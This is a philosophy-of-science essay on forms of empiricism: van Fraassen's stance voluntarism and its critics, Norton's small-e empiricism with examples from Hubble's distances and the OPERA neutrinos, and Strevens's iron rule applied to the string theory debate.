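Van Fraassen's theory of rationality, voluntarism, permits any combination of beliefs and policies that does not defeat itself by its holder's own standards, so he does not say that metaphysicians are irrational. A person's beliefs can defeat themselves if her probabilities do not fit together. Suppose a woman is 60 per cent sure that it will rain tomorrow and 60 per cent sure that it will not. By her own estimates, 60p is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and for a ticket that pays £1 if it stays dry. If she buys both, she spends £1.20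 and gets back £1 whatever the weather.

Critics worried that this leaves too much freedom. Van Fraassen introduced stances partly because empiricists had to tolerate rival factual claims, but Chakravartty sees no reason not to extend the same tolerance to rival stances, which would leave empiricists no better placed to reject metaphysics than before. For more on this point, he refers readers to Lipton's *Epistemic Options*. Lipton thought van Fraassen's new epistemology important but found voluntarism very hard to state clearly.

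Chakravartty also raises a difficulty that James Ladyman discusses at more length. Suppose a man reasons backwards from experience, expecting the next loaf of bread to poison him because every loaf so far has nourished him. His beliefs may be consistent. If his friends point out that his method has always failed, he takes this as a sign that it is about to succeed. He seems rational by van Fraassen's standard, and many people will think that this refutes the standard. Chakravartty suggests repairing it by also requiring ordinary inductive reasoning, since empiricists and metaphysicians both rely on it. That would rule out the man with the bread without affecting the dispute over metaphysics.

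Chakravartty then puts van Fraassen in a dilemma. If metaphysics is a rational stance, an empiricist who criticises it from within her own stance only reports that it does not suit her values, which a metaphysician can accept. She would do better to show that metaphysics fails by its own standards, but if she succeeds, van Fraassen is wrong to call it a rational stance. Chakravartty recommends this second kind of argument anyway. He thinks the better debates between realists and their opponents already work this way, as when someone asks a realist how our best theories can be approximately true if scientists keep replacing them with very different ones.

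In reply, van Fraassen compares empiricism to opposition to slavery. The Greeks and Romans saw little wrong with slavery, and an opponent today could not refute somebody who shared none of her values. She still thinks that people have slowly gained a moral insight, and not that her opposition is just a matter of taste. She is entitled to say so, although calling it an insight is a value judgement. Van Fraassen thinks it would be self-undermining to say "Torture is wrong, but that is merely my personal preference".

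The comparison with slavery shows that a person can be consistent and still be open to serious criticism, which Chakravartty's dilemma tends to obscure. It is less clear that metaphysicians are open to such criticism. An opponent of slavery can point to suffering that the slaveholder would mind if it were his own. It is hard to find anything comparable in a disagreement about universals.

Van Fraassen's better reply is that he and the metaphysicians share many values because they belong to the same philosophical tradition. They agree that a statement needs real content as well as correct grammar, and that philosophers should use methods suited to their goals. He can therefore challenge a metaphysician who claims to seek the truth but chooses theories because they are intellectually satisfying. Jauernig suggested that metaphysicians could openly aim at satisfying accounts of how the world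 might be, without presenting them as true, and van Fraassen said he had no objection to this.

But this argument relies on the metaphysicians' own standards. If it works, those who go on claiming to seek the truth are sabotaging themselves, which is van Fraassen's definition of irrationality. He would then have to say that metaphysics is permissible in some forms but irrational in the form most metaphysicians prefer. That position is reasonable, but less tolerant than voluntarism first sounds.

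### How much a tolerant theory must tolerate

Most of the recent debate concerns Chakravartty's own theory of stances, from his 2017 book *Scientific Ontology*. There, a stance largely determines how much risk of error a person will accept in forming beliefs. Given the same fossils, one palaeontologist may conclude that dinosaurs such as *Tyrannosaurus* had lips while another suspends judgement. William James pointed out that we can go wrong by believing too much, and so accepting falsehoods, or by believing too little, and so missing truths. *Meta-Stance Choice in the Scientific Realism Debate* (Pils 2025) recounts Alison Wylie's 1986 suggestion that opponents of realism choose to minimise the risk of error, while realists are more willing to run it.

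Pincock (2024), in *Defending a Realist Stance*, agrees that realism depends on a stance, one that allows us to infer a theory's truth from how well it explains the evidence, but argues that realists should regard this stance as rationally obligatory. In an earlier draft he argued that someone who thinks other stances equally rational has to admit that there is no reason in favour of her own. Chakravartty (2023), in *Resolving Debates about Scientific Realism*, replies that this confuses having a reason with having an obligation. The two do differ, since someone may have good reasons to become a doctor even if becoming a teacher would have been just as rational. But beliefs, unlike careers, are supposed to be true, so a realist who thinks that the evidence for electrons would equally justify suspending judgement may wonder why she believes in them.

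*Stance Pluralism, Scientology and the Problem of Relativism* (Van der Merwe, 2022) uses Scientology to challenge Chakravartty's account of stances. Chakravartty asks a stance to be internally consistent and to respect the results of empirical inquiry. Van der Merwe argues that the stance behind Scientology passes both tests, at least as Chakravartty states them. Scientologists regard their counselling as an experimental practice. Counsellors use a meter that registers electrical changes in the skin, and compare the movements of its needle with a person's answers. They then place the person on an emotional scale, which they use to predict behaviour. A study of members published in 1988 found that those who had spent longer in the church showed greater social ease. Van der Merwe says that if Chakravartty's theory cannot exclude this stance, it leads to a debilitating relativism. He proposes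 ranking stances by how closely they keep to what we can detect empirically.

Chakravartty answers that a close look at such cases will often reveal an inconsistency. A creationist may say that evidence matters but override it whenever it threatens his religion, and Chakravartty thinks prominent Scientologists have let economic motives interfere in a similar way. Van der Merwe doubts that this is true of everyone, because many Scientologists and some creationists seem sincere. Chakravartty then argues that even if a consistent pseudoscientist exists, we gain nothing by telling him that our own stance is the only rational one. We can only compare values and policies with him and try to persuade him.

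This is sensible advice about persuasion, but whether someone's beliefs are unreasonable is a separate question from whether we can talk him out of them. A critic of voluntarism wants to know whether the consistent pseudoscientist is making a mistake, and Chakravartty's answer allows that he may not be. Kusch (2020), in *Relativism in the Philosophy of Science*, thinks a relativist can resist that conclusion. He reads van Fraassen's voluntarism as a form of relativism, and distinguishes defensible relativism from the idea that "anything goes" and all scientific results are on a par.

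Bryant, in *A Thousand Flowers on the Road to Epistemic Anarchy*, offers one way to draw the line. She argues that Chakravartty is too permissive because there are objective truths about which methods serve a given aim. Van Fraassen can accept some of this, since he thinks it irrational to adopt a policy while believing that an available rival is much more likely to succeed. Bryant's point goes further, because a Scientologist who uses an E-meter to predict how people will behave may be using a bad method even if he is convinced it is good, and researchers can check by comparing his predictions with what people do. If he uses the meter only because he finds the sessions comforting, failed predictions give him no reason to stop.

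## Empiricism limited to claims about the world: Norton's account of scientific practice

Van Fraassen avoids self-defeat by treating empiricism as an attitude. Norton, a historian and philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, keeps it as a thesis but limits it to contingent statements. He thinks scientists already hold a better version of empiricism than philosophers do. When scientists call a science empirical, they mean that it consists of reports of observation and experiment and whatever people can infer from them. They don't require these inferences to stop at what people have observed.

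Norton's small-e empiricism keeps the Big-E claim that experience alone informs us about the world, but drops the claim that experience teaches us nothing beyond its own content. It holds that experience gives inductive support to the contingent propositions of science, and that this support "is the only means of providing support for these contingent propositions".

The first clause is about what experience can do, so it allows that some sciences may never get strong evidence. A disaster can destroy an archaeological site before anyone digs there, and particle physicists cannot study processes that need far more energy than their accelerators supply. The second clause allows support to pass through other propositions. Kepler's laws of planetary motion follow from Newton's theory, so a student who accepts the theory needs no further observations to accept the laws, although the theory itself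 needed support from observation.

### Experience as a physical process

Norton takes experience to be a physical process that runs continuously from the thing we are studying to us, whereas Locke and his successors took it to be what the sense organs deliver to the mind. Light and sound are such processes, and so is carrying a sample to a laboratory. Chemists could once detect arsenic by smell, because molecules of arsine gas drifted into their noses and smelled of garlic. The process need not involve anyone's senses. On some food production lines, a camera detects a defective item and triggers a blast of air that knocks it off the line, with nobody watching. On this view, experience has authority because the process reaches the thing itself, whether or not it involves human senses.

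In an observation, the thing being studied affects the nearest stage of a process, which affects the next, and so on, and we reason back through these stages to the thing itself. When the volcano Krakatoa erupted in August 1883, the chief of police on the island of Rodrigues, nearly 3,000 miles away, reported sounds like the distant roar of heavy guns. Strachey, an investigator, later compiled 94 reports from around the world, estimated that the sound had travelled at about 700 miles per hour, and compared the times. "People heard Krakatoa on Rodrigues" is therefore already a conclusion from the reports and their timing. Norton argues that pure observation does not end and theory begin at any point in such a process. Some stages are closer to the volcano than others, and scientists start their account at whichever stage is convenient.

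His main example is Edwin Hubble's 1929 discovery that galaxies are moving away from us at speeds proportional to their distances. Glowing material in a galaxy gives off light at characteristic wavelengths. As the light crosses expanding space, its wavelengths stretch towards the red. A telescope collects the light, and an instrument spreads it into a spectrum and records it as lines on a photographic plate.

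Astronomers use the spacing of the lines on the plate to infer the wavelengths of the light that arrived. Because a whole pattern of familiar lines has shifted together, the light probably left the galaxy with the usual pattern and changed on the way. The size of the shift is then evidence of the galaxy's speed. Astronomers also generalize from the galaxies they have measured to the ones they haven't.

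### How astronomers corrected Hubble's distances

The distances were harder to measure. A lamp that looks a quarter as bright as an identical lamp is twice as far away, so Hubble could work out a star's distance if he knew how much light it gave out. Henrietta Leavitt had found in 1912 that stars called Cepheids brighten and dim over several days, and that the slower the cycle, the more light the star gives out. Hubble timed Cepheids in the Andromeda galaxy and put it about 275,000 parsecs away, or roughly 900,000 light years. He then used Andromeda to estimate how much light the brightest stars in any galaxy give out, and so judge the distances of galaxies whose Cepheids he could not pick out. He concluded that a galaxy's speed increases by about 500 kilometres per second for every megaparsec (a million parsecs) of distance.

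In 1944 Walter Baade reported that there are two kinds of Cepheid. One kind turned out to be 1.5 magnitudes brighter than the other for the same length of cycle, which is a factor of 10^(1.5/2.5), or about four. Hubble had applied the figures for the fainter kind to stars of the brighter kind. The Cepheids in Andromeda were giving out about four times as much light as he thought, so they had to be twice as far away to look as faint as they did. His other distances depended on Andromeda's and had to double too.

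The speeds did not change, so speed was still proportional to distance, but Hubble's constant of 500 was too large by at least a factor of two. With this and other corrections, three astronomers lowered it to 180 in 1956. Two years later Allan Sandage pointed out that some of Hubble's "brightest stars" were clouds of glowing gas, and estimated the constant at about 75. The modern value is roughly 70.

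Norton calls this procedure "winding back". Scientists return to earlier stages of the process, where they have relied on fewer assumptions, and check each inference from there. Baade accepted Hubble's photographs but disputed one assumption Hubble used to interpret them. Scientists can usually step back to a description that does not include the disputed assumption, which is Norton's answer to philosophers who say that observation is too mixed up with theory to test theories fairly.

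Winding back requires good records and sometimes a lucky discovery. In the 1920s Albert Michelson measured the speed of light between two Californian mountains 35 kilometres apart. Surveyors had measured the distance to within one part in two million, but an earthquake may then have changed it by several feet. Nobody had remeasured it, so his result could not be corrected. Enrico Fermi's records were better. In 1934 he bombarded uranium with neutrons and thought he had probably made a new element, number 93, because chemical tests had ruled out uranium and its neighbours. He had assumed that a neutron could change an atom's atomic number only slightly. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might break into large pieces, but she had no evidence. Physicists recognised the gap in Fermi's argument only when others discovered nuclear fission in 1939.

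### When theory overrules an observation

Scientists often reject an observation because it conflicts with a theory, though one might expect the observation to prevail if experience is the final authority. In 2011, for example, the OPERA group timed neutrinos travelling from CERN to the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy and found that they had apparently beaten light by about 25 parts in a million. *Why not Big-E Empiricism* (2025), an earlier draft of Norton's chapter on the subject, gives the significance of the result as six sigma, which means that random scatter would produce so large a difference only about once in a billion tries. Many physicists, including some in the group, doubted the result anyway because it contradicted special relativity. They were right, as the group had overlooked several sources of error, including a loose fibre-optic cable. The sigma figure covers only random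 error, but a loose cable can shift every measurement the same way, in which case more data make the mistaken result look more certain.

The immunologist Jacques Benveniste and his colleagues reported in *Nature* in 1988 that an antibody solution could still affect human blood cells after they had diluted it by a factor of 10^120. Even if they had started with a whole mole of antibody (about 6 × 10^23 molecules), far more than they would have needed, the chance that even one molecule remained would have been less than one in 10^96. *Nature* printed the paper with a note of reservation and sent a team, including the stage magician James Randi, to the laboratory. The team concluded that the effect was spurious.

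Norton thinks cases like these are awkward for Big-E empiricists. If experience teaches us nothing beyond its own content, the OPERA reading is just one more experience. It doesn't contradict earlier readings, which came from other particles on other days. To reject it, a physicist needs the general claim that nothing travels faster than light, and a Big-E empiricist says that experience gives us no reason to believe such claims. A small-e empiricist can say that a century of observations strongly supports relativity and outweighs one surprising result.

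Sometimes neither side has enough authority to settle the matter. In a 2019 comparison, measurements of exploding stars gave a Hubble constant of 74.03, while measurements of radiation left over from the early universe gave 67.27. The difference was 4.4 sigma, and Norton reports that cosmologists have not resolved it.

Besides the lack of a clean line between observation and theory, Norton has two other main objections to Big-E empiricism. First, he thinks it is irrational to grant that the evidence strongly supports a conclusion and then refuse to draw it. He compares the Big-E empiricist to Lewis Carroll's tortoise, which accepts the premises of a valid argument but not its conclusion. Second, he argues that Big-E empiricists cannot explain why experience is a good guide. A small-e empiricist can say that we learn about distant galaxies because light really travels from them to us, but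 for a Big-E empiricist light waves are only a useful device for predicting experiences.

### What a constructive empiricist can answer

Norton treats van Fraassen's constructive empiricism as the leading modern form of Big-E empiricism, but it fits that description only loosely. A constructive empiricist who accepts relativity believes that it is right about everything observable, including things nobody will ever look at. She therefore expects that properly working clocks will never show neutrinos arriving before light. If clocks do show this, she has reason to suspect the equipment without believing what relativity implies about unobservable things. She can also treat any observation report as fallible, and she doesn't need a sharp line between the observable and the unobservable as long as there are clear cases of each.

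Norton considers a similar reply, that a theory can correct one observation only because it sums up many others. He answers that when so many observations fit together under one theory, they support its truth. But constructive empiricists dispute this, because they think the agreement supports only the theory's accuracy about observable things.

She has more trouble explaining why she believes even that much, since it also goes far beyond the observations anyone has made. Van Fraassen has called inductive logic "a make-believe theory", and his voluntarism permits beliefs without requiring them. He can therefore distrust the OPERA result himself, but he will find it hard to say that a consistent person who accepts it and gives up relativity is reasoning badly. Norton's complaint about irrationality does have force here.

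Van Fraassen also argues from probability. If a theory is true, it is accurate about everything observable, so its truth can never be more probable than its accuracy. Norton replies that both may be very probable, in which case we should believe both. He adds that a theory's basic laws often imply nothing observable on their own. The laws of thermodynamics yield predictions about a real gas only when combined with an equation for that gas, which may be a poor one, so the laws may be more probable than the predictions. This second reply is weaker, because van Fraassen can count the equation as part of the theory, and the truth of that larger theory is still no more probable than its accuracy.

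Heisenberg built his 1925 version of quantum mechanics only from quantities that were observable in principle, and left out the paths of electrons inside atoms. When he met Einstein in Berlin in 1926, Einstein objected that an electron's track is plainly visible in a cloud chamber, and that it was absurd to suppose the electron had a path there but none inside the atom. Heisenberg answered that Einstein had used the same strategy when he removed absolute time from physics. According to Heisenberg, Einstein admitted that he might have done so but said it was "nonsense all the same". Norton sides with Einstein, but he concedes that restricting a theory to observables can help physicists clear away old assumptions. A constructive empiricist could reasonably give this strategy more weight than Norton does, since it helped in the discovery of both special relativity and quantum mechanics.

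### The record of other methods

The second clause, with its "only", is harder to defend. In an earlier draft, *Small-e empiricism Defined and Defended*, Norton remarks that the long tradition of writing on empiricism contains almost no sustained argument for it as a general doctrine. His own argument begins with the track record of empiricism's rivals, which he sorts into Platonic insight, innate or intuitive ideas, and revelation. He says they succeed only after the fact, by recovering results that observers have already established.

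In 1596 Kepler explained the number and spacing of the planets by fitting the five regular solids, such as the cube and the tetrahedron, between six spheres. The scheme worked for the six planets then known, but astronomers later found more. Einstein said in a 1933 lecture that nature realises "the simplest conceivable mathematical ideas", and showed that this principle led to his own theory of gravity and to Maxwell's equations, both of which physicists already had. He then used it to search for a unified field theory for more than two decades, without success.

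In the most striking case, the astronomer Arthur Eddington calculated from pure theory in 1933 that the speed of galaxies should increase by 500 to 1,000 kilometres per second for every megaparsec of distance. He thought it remarkable that observations matched his result. They matched only because Hubble's distances were wrong, an error that astronomers did not correct for another twenty years.

Norton (2026), in *Applications of small-e empiricism*, a companion volume, argues that thought experiments are arguments in picturesque form, and can teach us contingent truths only if their premises include some. He is replying to the philosopher James Robert Brown, who holds that some thought experiments let us see laws of nature directly with the mind, which would make them an exception to empiricism. Norton has also constructed pairs of thought experiments with contradictory conclusions. If thought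 experiments are arguments, we can look for the faulty step in one of the pair, whereas if they are direct perceptions of laws, we can say only that someone misperceived.

Norton argues that simplicity helps scientists choose a theory only where it stands in for facts they already know, so their preference for simple theories does not give them a reason independent of experience. The rule "choose the simplest curve" is not enough to decide which curve to use. Someone plotting the pressure of a gas against its density will start with a straight line, but someone plotting the height of the tide will start with a sine curve, because tides repeat.

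Norton thinks that where experience has no bearing, philosophers have only consistency to guide them, so their debates never end. For example, some argue about whether only the present is real, or the past and future are too. Norton once proposed, as a spoof, that future events are real and stop being real as they pass. He later found the idea in lists of views about time, under the name "shrinking block", though one author calls it a rarely held position.

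He also offers an explanation for the rivals' failure. Scientists have identified many processes that can carry information to us, such as light, sound, seismic waves and gravitational waves, but none that could carry the number of planets to someone who only reflects. For the same reason, people who rely on insight cannot trace a mistake to its source, whereas astronomers traced the error in Hubble's distances.

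### What kind of claim "only" is

Norton's title drops the skepticism of Big-E empiricism, but his doctrine still holds that only experience can support a contingent claim. That "only" got earlier empiricists into trouble, because we can ask what supports the doctrine itself.

The "only" clause is naturally read as a contingent claim, supported by the record of the rival methods and the physics of how information travels. Both kinds of evidence come from experience, so the clause can meet its own standard. This is Quine's strategy, and it requires inductive inference to be legitimate. Norton defends induction with his material theory of induction, in which background facts justify each inference. Some people will also find it suspicious to use physics based on experience to justify relying on experience.

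The strength of Norton's evidence depends partly on how he chose his cases. He calls it "a dangerous practice" to generalise from a few historical examples, because it is easy to pick ones that suit us, and he says he uses history mainly to illustrate claims he has supported by other arguments. But when he defends the word "only", he uses history as evidence, appealing first to what he calls a simple historical fact, that nobody has found another method that works.

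A fair count should include the apparent successes of mathematical reasoning. In 1931 the physicist Paul Dirac predicted a particle like the electron but with positive charge, largely by working out what the mathematics of his equation implied, and Carl Anderson found it the next year. Norton can say that the equation combined quantum mechanics with special relativity, which both had strong support from observation. But Einstein's unified field theory also started from well-supported theories. If we credit Dirac's success to experience and blame Einstein's failure on pure mathematics, no case will count against Norton. He needs a way of sorting the cases that does not depend on how they turned out. He could look at what guided the new step in each case, though mathematical considerations guided much of Dirac's work too.

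Still, the record could have supported rationalism. If Eddington's pure theory had given a Hubble constant of 70 in 1933, when observations seemed to show 500, and astronomers had gradually come to accept his figure, that would have been serious evidence for his method. A few more such successes would be hard to explain away. Rationalists have had a long time to produce them, so the lack of clear examples is some evidence against their view.

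The physical argument gives a reason to expect failure in cases nobody has examined, but it also makes the clause less bold than it sounds. In the companion volume, Norton considers undiscovered methods and says that any method with a physical link to its subject counts as empirical "by definition". So the woman who names the hidden cards would be learning from experience if an unknown kind of radiation reached her brain. An inborn expectation shaped by natural selection might also count as empirical, since Norton allows that experience may inform innate ideas indirectly. The remaining contingent claim is that nobody reliably learns facts about the world without some such link. This is well supported, but many rationalists who believe that evolution gave us our intuitions could accept it.

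Evidence that a method is unreliable is also not enough to show that it gives no support. Norton agrees with Kim that a description of how people form beliefs does not tell us which beliefs are justified. The historical record shows that unaided intuition is a poor guide to the number of planets. To conclude that it gives no support, Norton needs a principle about reasons, for instance that a method supports a belief only if it is reliable. He could say that this is part of what "support" means, but Bealer would then ask how he knows what it means, if not by intuition.

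### Why logic and mathematics are exempt

Norton does not apply his doctrine to mathematics, because mathematical statements are not contingent. This exemption can look like a way to avoid counterexamples, and it needs a defence because the argument from physical processes seems to threaten mathematics as well. We know that seven is prime, even though no signal reaches us from the number.

The number of planets could have been different, so I can know it only if something reaches me that would have been different too. Knowing that seven is prime requires no such signal, because seven could not have failed to be prime. This reason for treating the two cases differently does not depend on the need to save empiricism from self-defeat, so the exemption is not arbitrary in the way Kordig complained about. The exemption leaves open how people know mathematics, and someone could be a small-e empiricist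 about planets and a rationalist about numbers.

The exemption does not cover the "only" clause, which is a claim about what human beings can do and not a truth of logic. So Norton cannot prove it like a theorem and has to defend it with evidence.

"Nothing is red and green all over" is a harder case for Norton. He recognises only two classes of truth, the contingent and the logically necessary, and counts even the laws of nature as contingent generalisations of very wide scope. The statement about red and green does not seem to be a truth of logic. If it is therefore contingent, only experience can support it, and he has to explain why people are so sure of it without checking many objects. If he allows that some truths are necessary without being truths of logic, his claim that only experience can support contingent statements does not apply to them. Bealer could then accept everything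 Norton says about neutrinos and galaxies and still claim to know by intuition what counts as knowledge or as evidence.

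## Empiricism as a rule for scientific argument

Norton's "only" is a claim about what people can find out, so he has to support it with evidence. An empiricist can avoid that obligation by replacing the claim with a rule. Karl Popper did this in the 1930s, when he proposed falsifiability as a convention for science. Under this convention, scientists admit a theory only if some possible observation would refute it. The convention is not itself falsifiable, but it doesn't have to be, because nobody is proposing it as a scientific theory.

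Popper wanted to separate the empirical sciences from logic, mathematics and metaphysics, but he did not dismiss everything outside them. The historian Helge Kragh explains in Quanta Magazine's *A Fight for the Soul of Science* that Popper thought untestable speculation worthwhile because it might become testable later, as speculation about atoms did. In the same article, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci doubts that falsifiability distinguishes science from non-science at all. Astrology is falsifiable, and critics have falsified it many times, yet it is not a science. Another problem, raised by Quine, is that a failed prediction does not by itself show which belief is false.

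### The iron rule

The philosopher Michael Strevens thinks scientists share a rule about arguments, not a test for theories. He states the rule in two parts in "The Iron Rule of Explanation", a chapter of his book *The Knowledge Machine* (2020). First, scientists should strive to settle all arguments by empirical testing. Second, to test two hypotheses against each other, they should perform an experiment or measurement with a possible outcome that one hypothesis can explain, given its accompanying assumptions, and the other cannot.

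Strevens illustrates the iron rule with an invented dispute from about 1830, when some physicists thought that heat was a fluid, called caloric, and others that it was the motion of small particles. The Sun's heat crosses empty space, where there are no particles to move, so a defender of the particle theory suggests that heat turns into rays for the journey. Her opponent calls this a desperate attempt to save the theory. Under the iron rule, they can go on arguing by timing heat as it crosses a vacuum, with and without a pane of glass in the way. Rays should pass through the glass almost without slowing, while a fluid should be stopped or delayed. If the glass makes no difference, the caloric theorist can reply that it has holes big enough for so fine a fluid, and they can then try a stack of panes. Neither of them has to hold any particular belief to follow the rule, which Strevens calls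 "a rule for doing rather than thinking".

The words "all arguments" in the iron rule cover only official scientific argument, in places such as journals and conference presentations, so the rule does not defeat itself. Strevens compares it to the rules of chess. No sequence of legal moves shows that bishops ought to move diagonally, and that is not a flaw in chess. Strevens can therefore defend his rule in a book, with history and philosophy, without breaking it.

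A person can follow the rule while rejecting strong empiricism. Strevens, in *The Supremacy of Observation*, gives the example of William Whewell, the Cambridge scholar who coined the word "scientist". Whewell saw in the fossil record that new populations of animals had several times replaced whole populations of old ones, and he believed that God had created the new ones. He thought theology was a reliable source of knowledge about such events. Yet in his 1837 history of the sciences, he insisted that geologists leave theology out and go only as far as their observations could take them. He was free to discuss God's part in nature elsewhere, and did so in a popular book.

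If a scientist says she follows the rule because only a test could be a reason to believe anything, she has returned to strong empiricism, and Russell's and Bealer's objections apply again. To avoid them, she needs a different reason for following the rule.

### Why anyone should follow it

Strevens's reason is about motivation. He thinks rival theories of nature often differ only in tiny details of their predictions, so scientists need very precise measurements to choose between them. Most people find such measurements tedious and would rather discuss large ideas, but they also love to win. If the only way to win is to produce a better measurement, ambitious people will put their energy into measuring.

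Andrew Schally, who shared a Nobel Prize with his rival Roger Guillemin, estimated that he had to process brain tissue from 160,000 pigs to get less than a thousandth of a gram of one hormone. He said a competitor had failed because he "never dared" to use the necessary brute force. The rule also helps people with opposite hopes work together. Some physicists who searched for the Higgs boson wanted to confirm the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, and others wanted to overturn it, but they agreed the experiment was worth its cost. Strevens thinks that as such evidence accumulates, scientists' opinions converge on the theory that explains all of it, whichever theory they preferred at first.

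This would have been hard to foresee. Strevens points out in *Science's Strategic Irrationality* that Aristotle already gave observation priority when it clashed with philosophy. The iron rule would have given Aristotle no new information and required him to ignore some that he had. Strevens thinks this is why science took so long to appear. In his account, Isaac Newton followed the rule by temperament before anyone stated it. Newton also practised alchemy and interpreted biblical prophecy, but he kept each inquiry separate and let nothing from the others into his physics.

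Strevens's reason is therefore a claim about history and psychology, and a defender of the rule can support it with evidence from experience without saying that no other support is possible. The historical evidence is not very strong, however, because printing, better lenses and the mathematical study of motion arrived at about the same time as the rule. Strevens argues that none of these was essential, since chemists, for example, made progress without advanced mathematics. This suggests that science could have managed without any one of them, but not that the rule would have worked if all of them had been missing. There has also been only one Scientific Revolution to study. The psychological part is more convincing, because it is easy to see why people would work harder on whatever their rivals have to accept. Like the case for Carnap's proposal, though, Strevens's argument matters only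 to people who share its aim, in this case finding out which theory of the natural world is right.

### Good reasons that the rule excludes

The most serious objection to the rule, which Strevens raises himself, is that it excludes good arguments along with bad ones. In *The War Against Beauty*, he asks whether a theory's beauty is evidence of its truth and finds that the record is mixed.

In 1821 the entomologist William Sharp Macleay proposed that every group of living things divides into five subgroups, each of which divides into five more. His followers drew diagrams of nested circles and predicted new groups wherever a circle had a gap. The young Charles Darwin wrote more than 80 pages trying to reconcile the scheme with evolution before he gave it up. Other naturalists found that Macleay's followers had often raised or lowered the rank of groups to get five.

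Murray Gell-Mann used similar reasoning in physics and was right. In 1961 he arranged many of the known particles in patterns with a mathematical symmetry. At a conference in July 1962 he heard about two newly discovered particles and realised that they and seven known ones filled all but one place in a pattern of ten. He predicted the missing particle's charge, mass and "strangeness" (a property he had introduced to explain how some particles decay), and experimenters at the Brookhaven laboratory found it in 1964. Gell-Mann said in an informal talk that beauty was a chief criterion for choosing the correct hypothesis, but never appealed to it in his official papers on the theory.

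Strevens concludes that a reasonable community would track how well considerations such as symmetry work in each field. It might find that symmetry is an excellent guide in fundamental physics and almost worthless in classifying animals, and weight it accordingly. Under the iron rule, scientists do not do this. Strevens calls this irrational and compares it to throwing away an unopened envelope that probably contains valuable information. But he argues that the irrationality is strategic, because if scientists could win arguments by appealing to beauty, they would spend less effort on measurement and lose more than they gained.

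This reply is incomplete, because scientists could presumably compete to produce good evidence of every kind. It also needs the premise that people are bad at judging non-empirical arguments fairly, especially their own. The physicist Carlo Rovelli argues in *The Dangers of Non-Empirical Confirmation* (2016) that people are blinded by their beliefs and pile up non-empirical arguments to support them. Scoring theories by beauty would have the same problem, since rivals would first have to agree on which theories were beautiful. Physicists do accept mathematical proofs in their journals when they work out what a theory implies, even though a proof is not an experiment. One reason they can do so is that an opponent can check each step.

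Strevens's word "irrational" also seems too strong. Gell-Mann still used the contents of the envelope to decide what to look for, and gave up only the right to cite them in public. Judges who exclude hearsay may exclude some true statements, but they are not being irrational if they have found that juries give hearsay too much weight. Still, a community that follows the rule will sometimes take longer to accept a theory that its members already have good reason to believe.

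### String theory as a test

The rule matters most where tests are unavailable. According to string theory, elementary particles are vibrating strings, and one of the vibrations corresponds to gravity, so the theory could unify gravity with the other forces. But the strings would be about 10 million billion times smaller than anything the Large Hadron Collider can resolve, and nobody knows how to observe nature at that scale.

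In December 2014 the cosmologists Ellis and Silk (2014) published *Defend the integrity of physics* in *Nature*, objecting to colleagues who, as they saw it, wanted to exempt sufficiently elegant theories from experimental testing. They said that physicists should ask what observation would persuade them to abandon a theory, and that if there is none, the theory is not scientific. They suggested that journals could reclassify speculative papers, for example as mathematical cosmology. They also complained that a failed search need not count against string theory, which requires an unseen partner for each known kind of particle, because its supporters can always say that the partners are too heavy for present machines. A physicist and former doctoral student of Silk's replied in a blog post, *Physics is not in danger of abandoning empiricism*, that the article mixed some well-argued points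 with muddled thinking.

Ellis and Silk were responding partly to Richard Dawid, a physicist who became a philosopher because he wanted to know why string theorists were so confident without experimental support. In *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013), he identified three arguments behind their confidence:

- **No alternatives.** Physicists have searched hard for another theory that unifies all the forces and have not found one.
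- **Past success.** The Standard Model also had no alternatives when physicists developed it, and experiments later confirmed it.
- **Unexpected explanations.** String theory has solved problems it was not designed to solve, such as explaining the entropy of black holes.

A simple example shows how the first argument works. Suppose that either one possible theory fits everything we know or ten do, and that we think these two cases equally likely. Suppose also that one of the possible theories is true, and that if there are ten, each is equally likely to be the true one. Before any search for rivals, the theory we have found has a 55 per cent chance of being true (half of 100 per cent plus half of 10 per cent). Suppose physicists then search for rivals and find none. If the search was 80 per cent likely to find a rival when any existed, the theory's chance of being true rises to 85 per cent.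 If the search was only 5 per cent likely to find one, the theory's chance rises to just over 56 per cent.

The strength of the argument therefore depends on how good physicists are at finding alternatives, which is why Dawid also needs the argument from past success. According to *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023), he thinks the arguments are compelling when at least two of them are present. Ellis and Silk reject the example's assumption that one of the unified theories is true, since gravity may differ from the other forces and need no unification with them. Rovelli rejects the premise that string theory has no alternatives. He helped found a rival theory, loop quantum gravity, though it describes gravity at the quantum scale without trying to unify it with the other forces. So whether string theory has a competitor depends partly on which problem we think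 physicists need to solve.

Dawid called this "non-empirical confirmation", but his arguments still depend on the observations that physicists searched and found no rival, and that earlier theories in the same position passed their tests. *Equivalent Gravities and Equivalence Principle* (2025) uses the term "meta-empirical" for this reason. Norton suggests in a 2025 draft, *The Twentieth Century Ascendance of "Empirical Science"*, that Dawid is probably endorsing the reach of empirical evidence by arguing that physicists already have enough of it.

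Even so, the arguments do not satisfy the iron rule. The failure to find a rival is a fact about physicists that strings do not explain, so it is not a test in Strevens's sense. The rule is stricter in this respect than the strong thesis that only experience is evidence, which is compatible with Dawid's arguments because their premises come from experience. Follows (2022), in *Debate, discover, disseminate*, a review of Strevens's book, reports that Strevens considers whether to relax the rule for string theory and urges scientists not to "meddle" with it. Physicists can still publish untested theories under the rule, as long as they intend them for testing.

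### The Munich workshop and after

Dawid organised the conference that Ellis and Silk had asked for, held in Munich from 7 to 9 December 2015. He acknowledged that non-empirical arguments could open "the floodgates", because anyone can find virtues in a favourite idea, but he thought it safer to discuss such arguments openly than to use them without admitting it. In *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017), he set out conditions that such arguments should meet and argued that his own three meet them. Rovelli objected that the word "confirmation" blurs the difference between a theory like atomic theory, which many experiments support, and one that nobody has tested.

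In one revealing exchange, David Gross, a Nobel laureate who supports string theory, said that Dawid had described how physicists gain confidence in a theory. The philosopher Peter Achinstein asked what they were confident of. Gross proposed defining confidence as "I will continue to work on it." Achinstein called that "pretty low", and Gross answered that for science it was the question that mattered. Ellis said afterwards that Gross had made clear that Dawid's criteria justify working on the theory but do not validate it, and he called this progress.

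So a leading supporter of string theory had defended a private reason for pursuing it, which the iron rule allows, and had not asked colleagues to accept the theory as established. Joseph Polchinski, another string theorist, was less cautious and used Dawid's arguments to calculate a 94 per cent probability that there are many universes.

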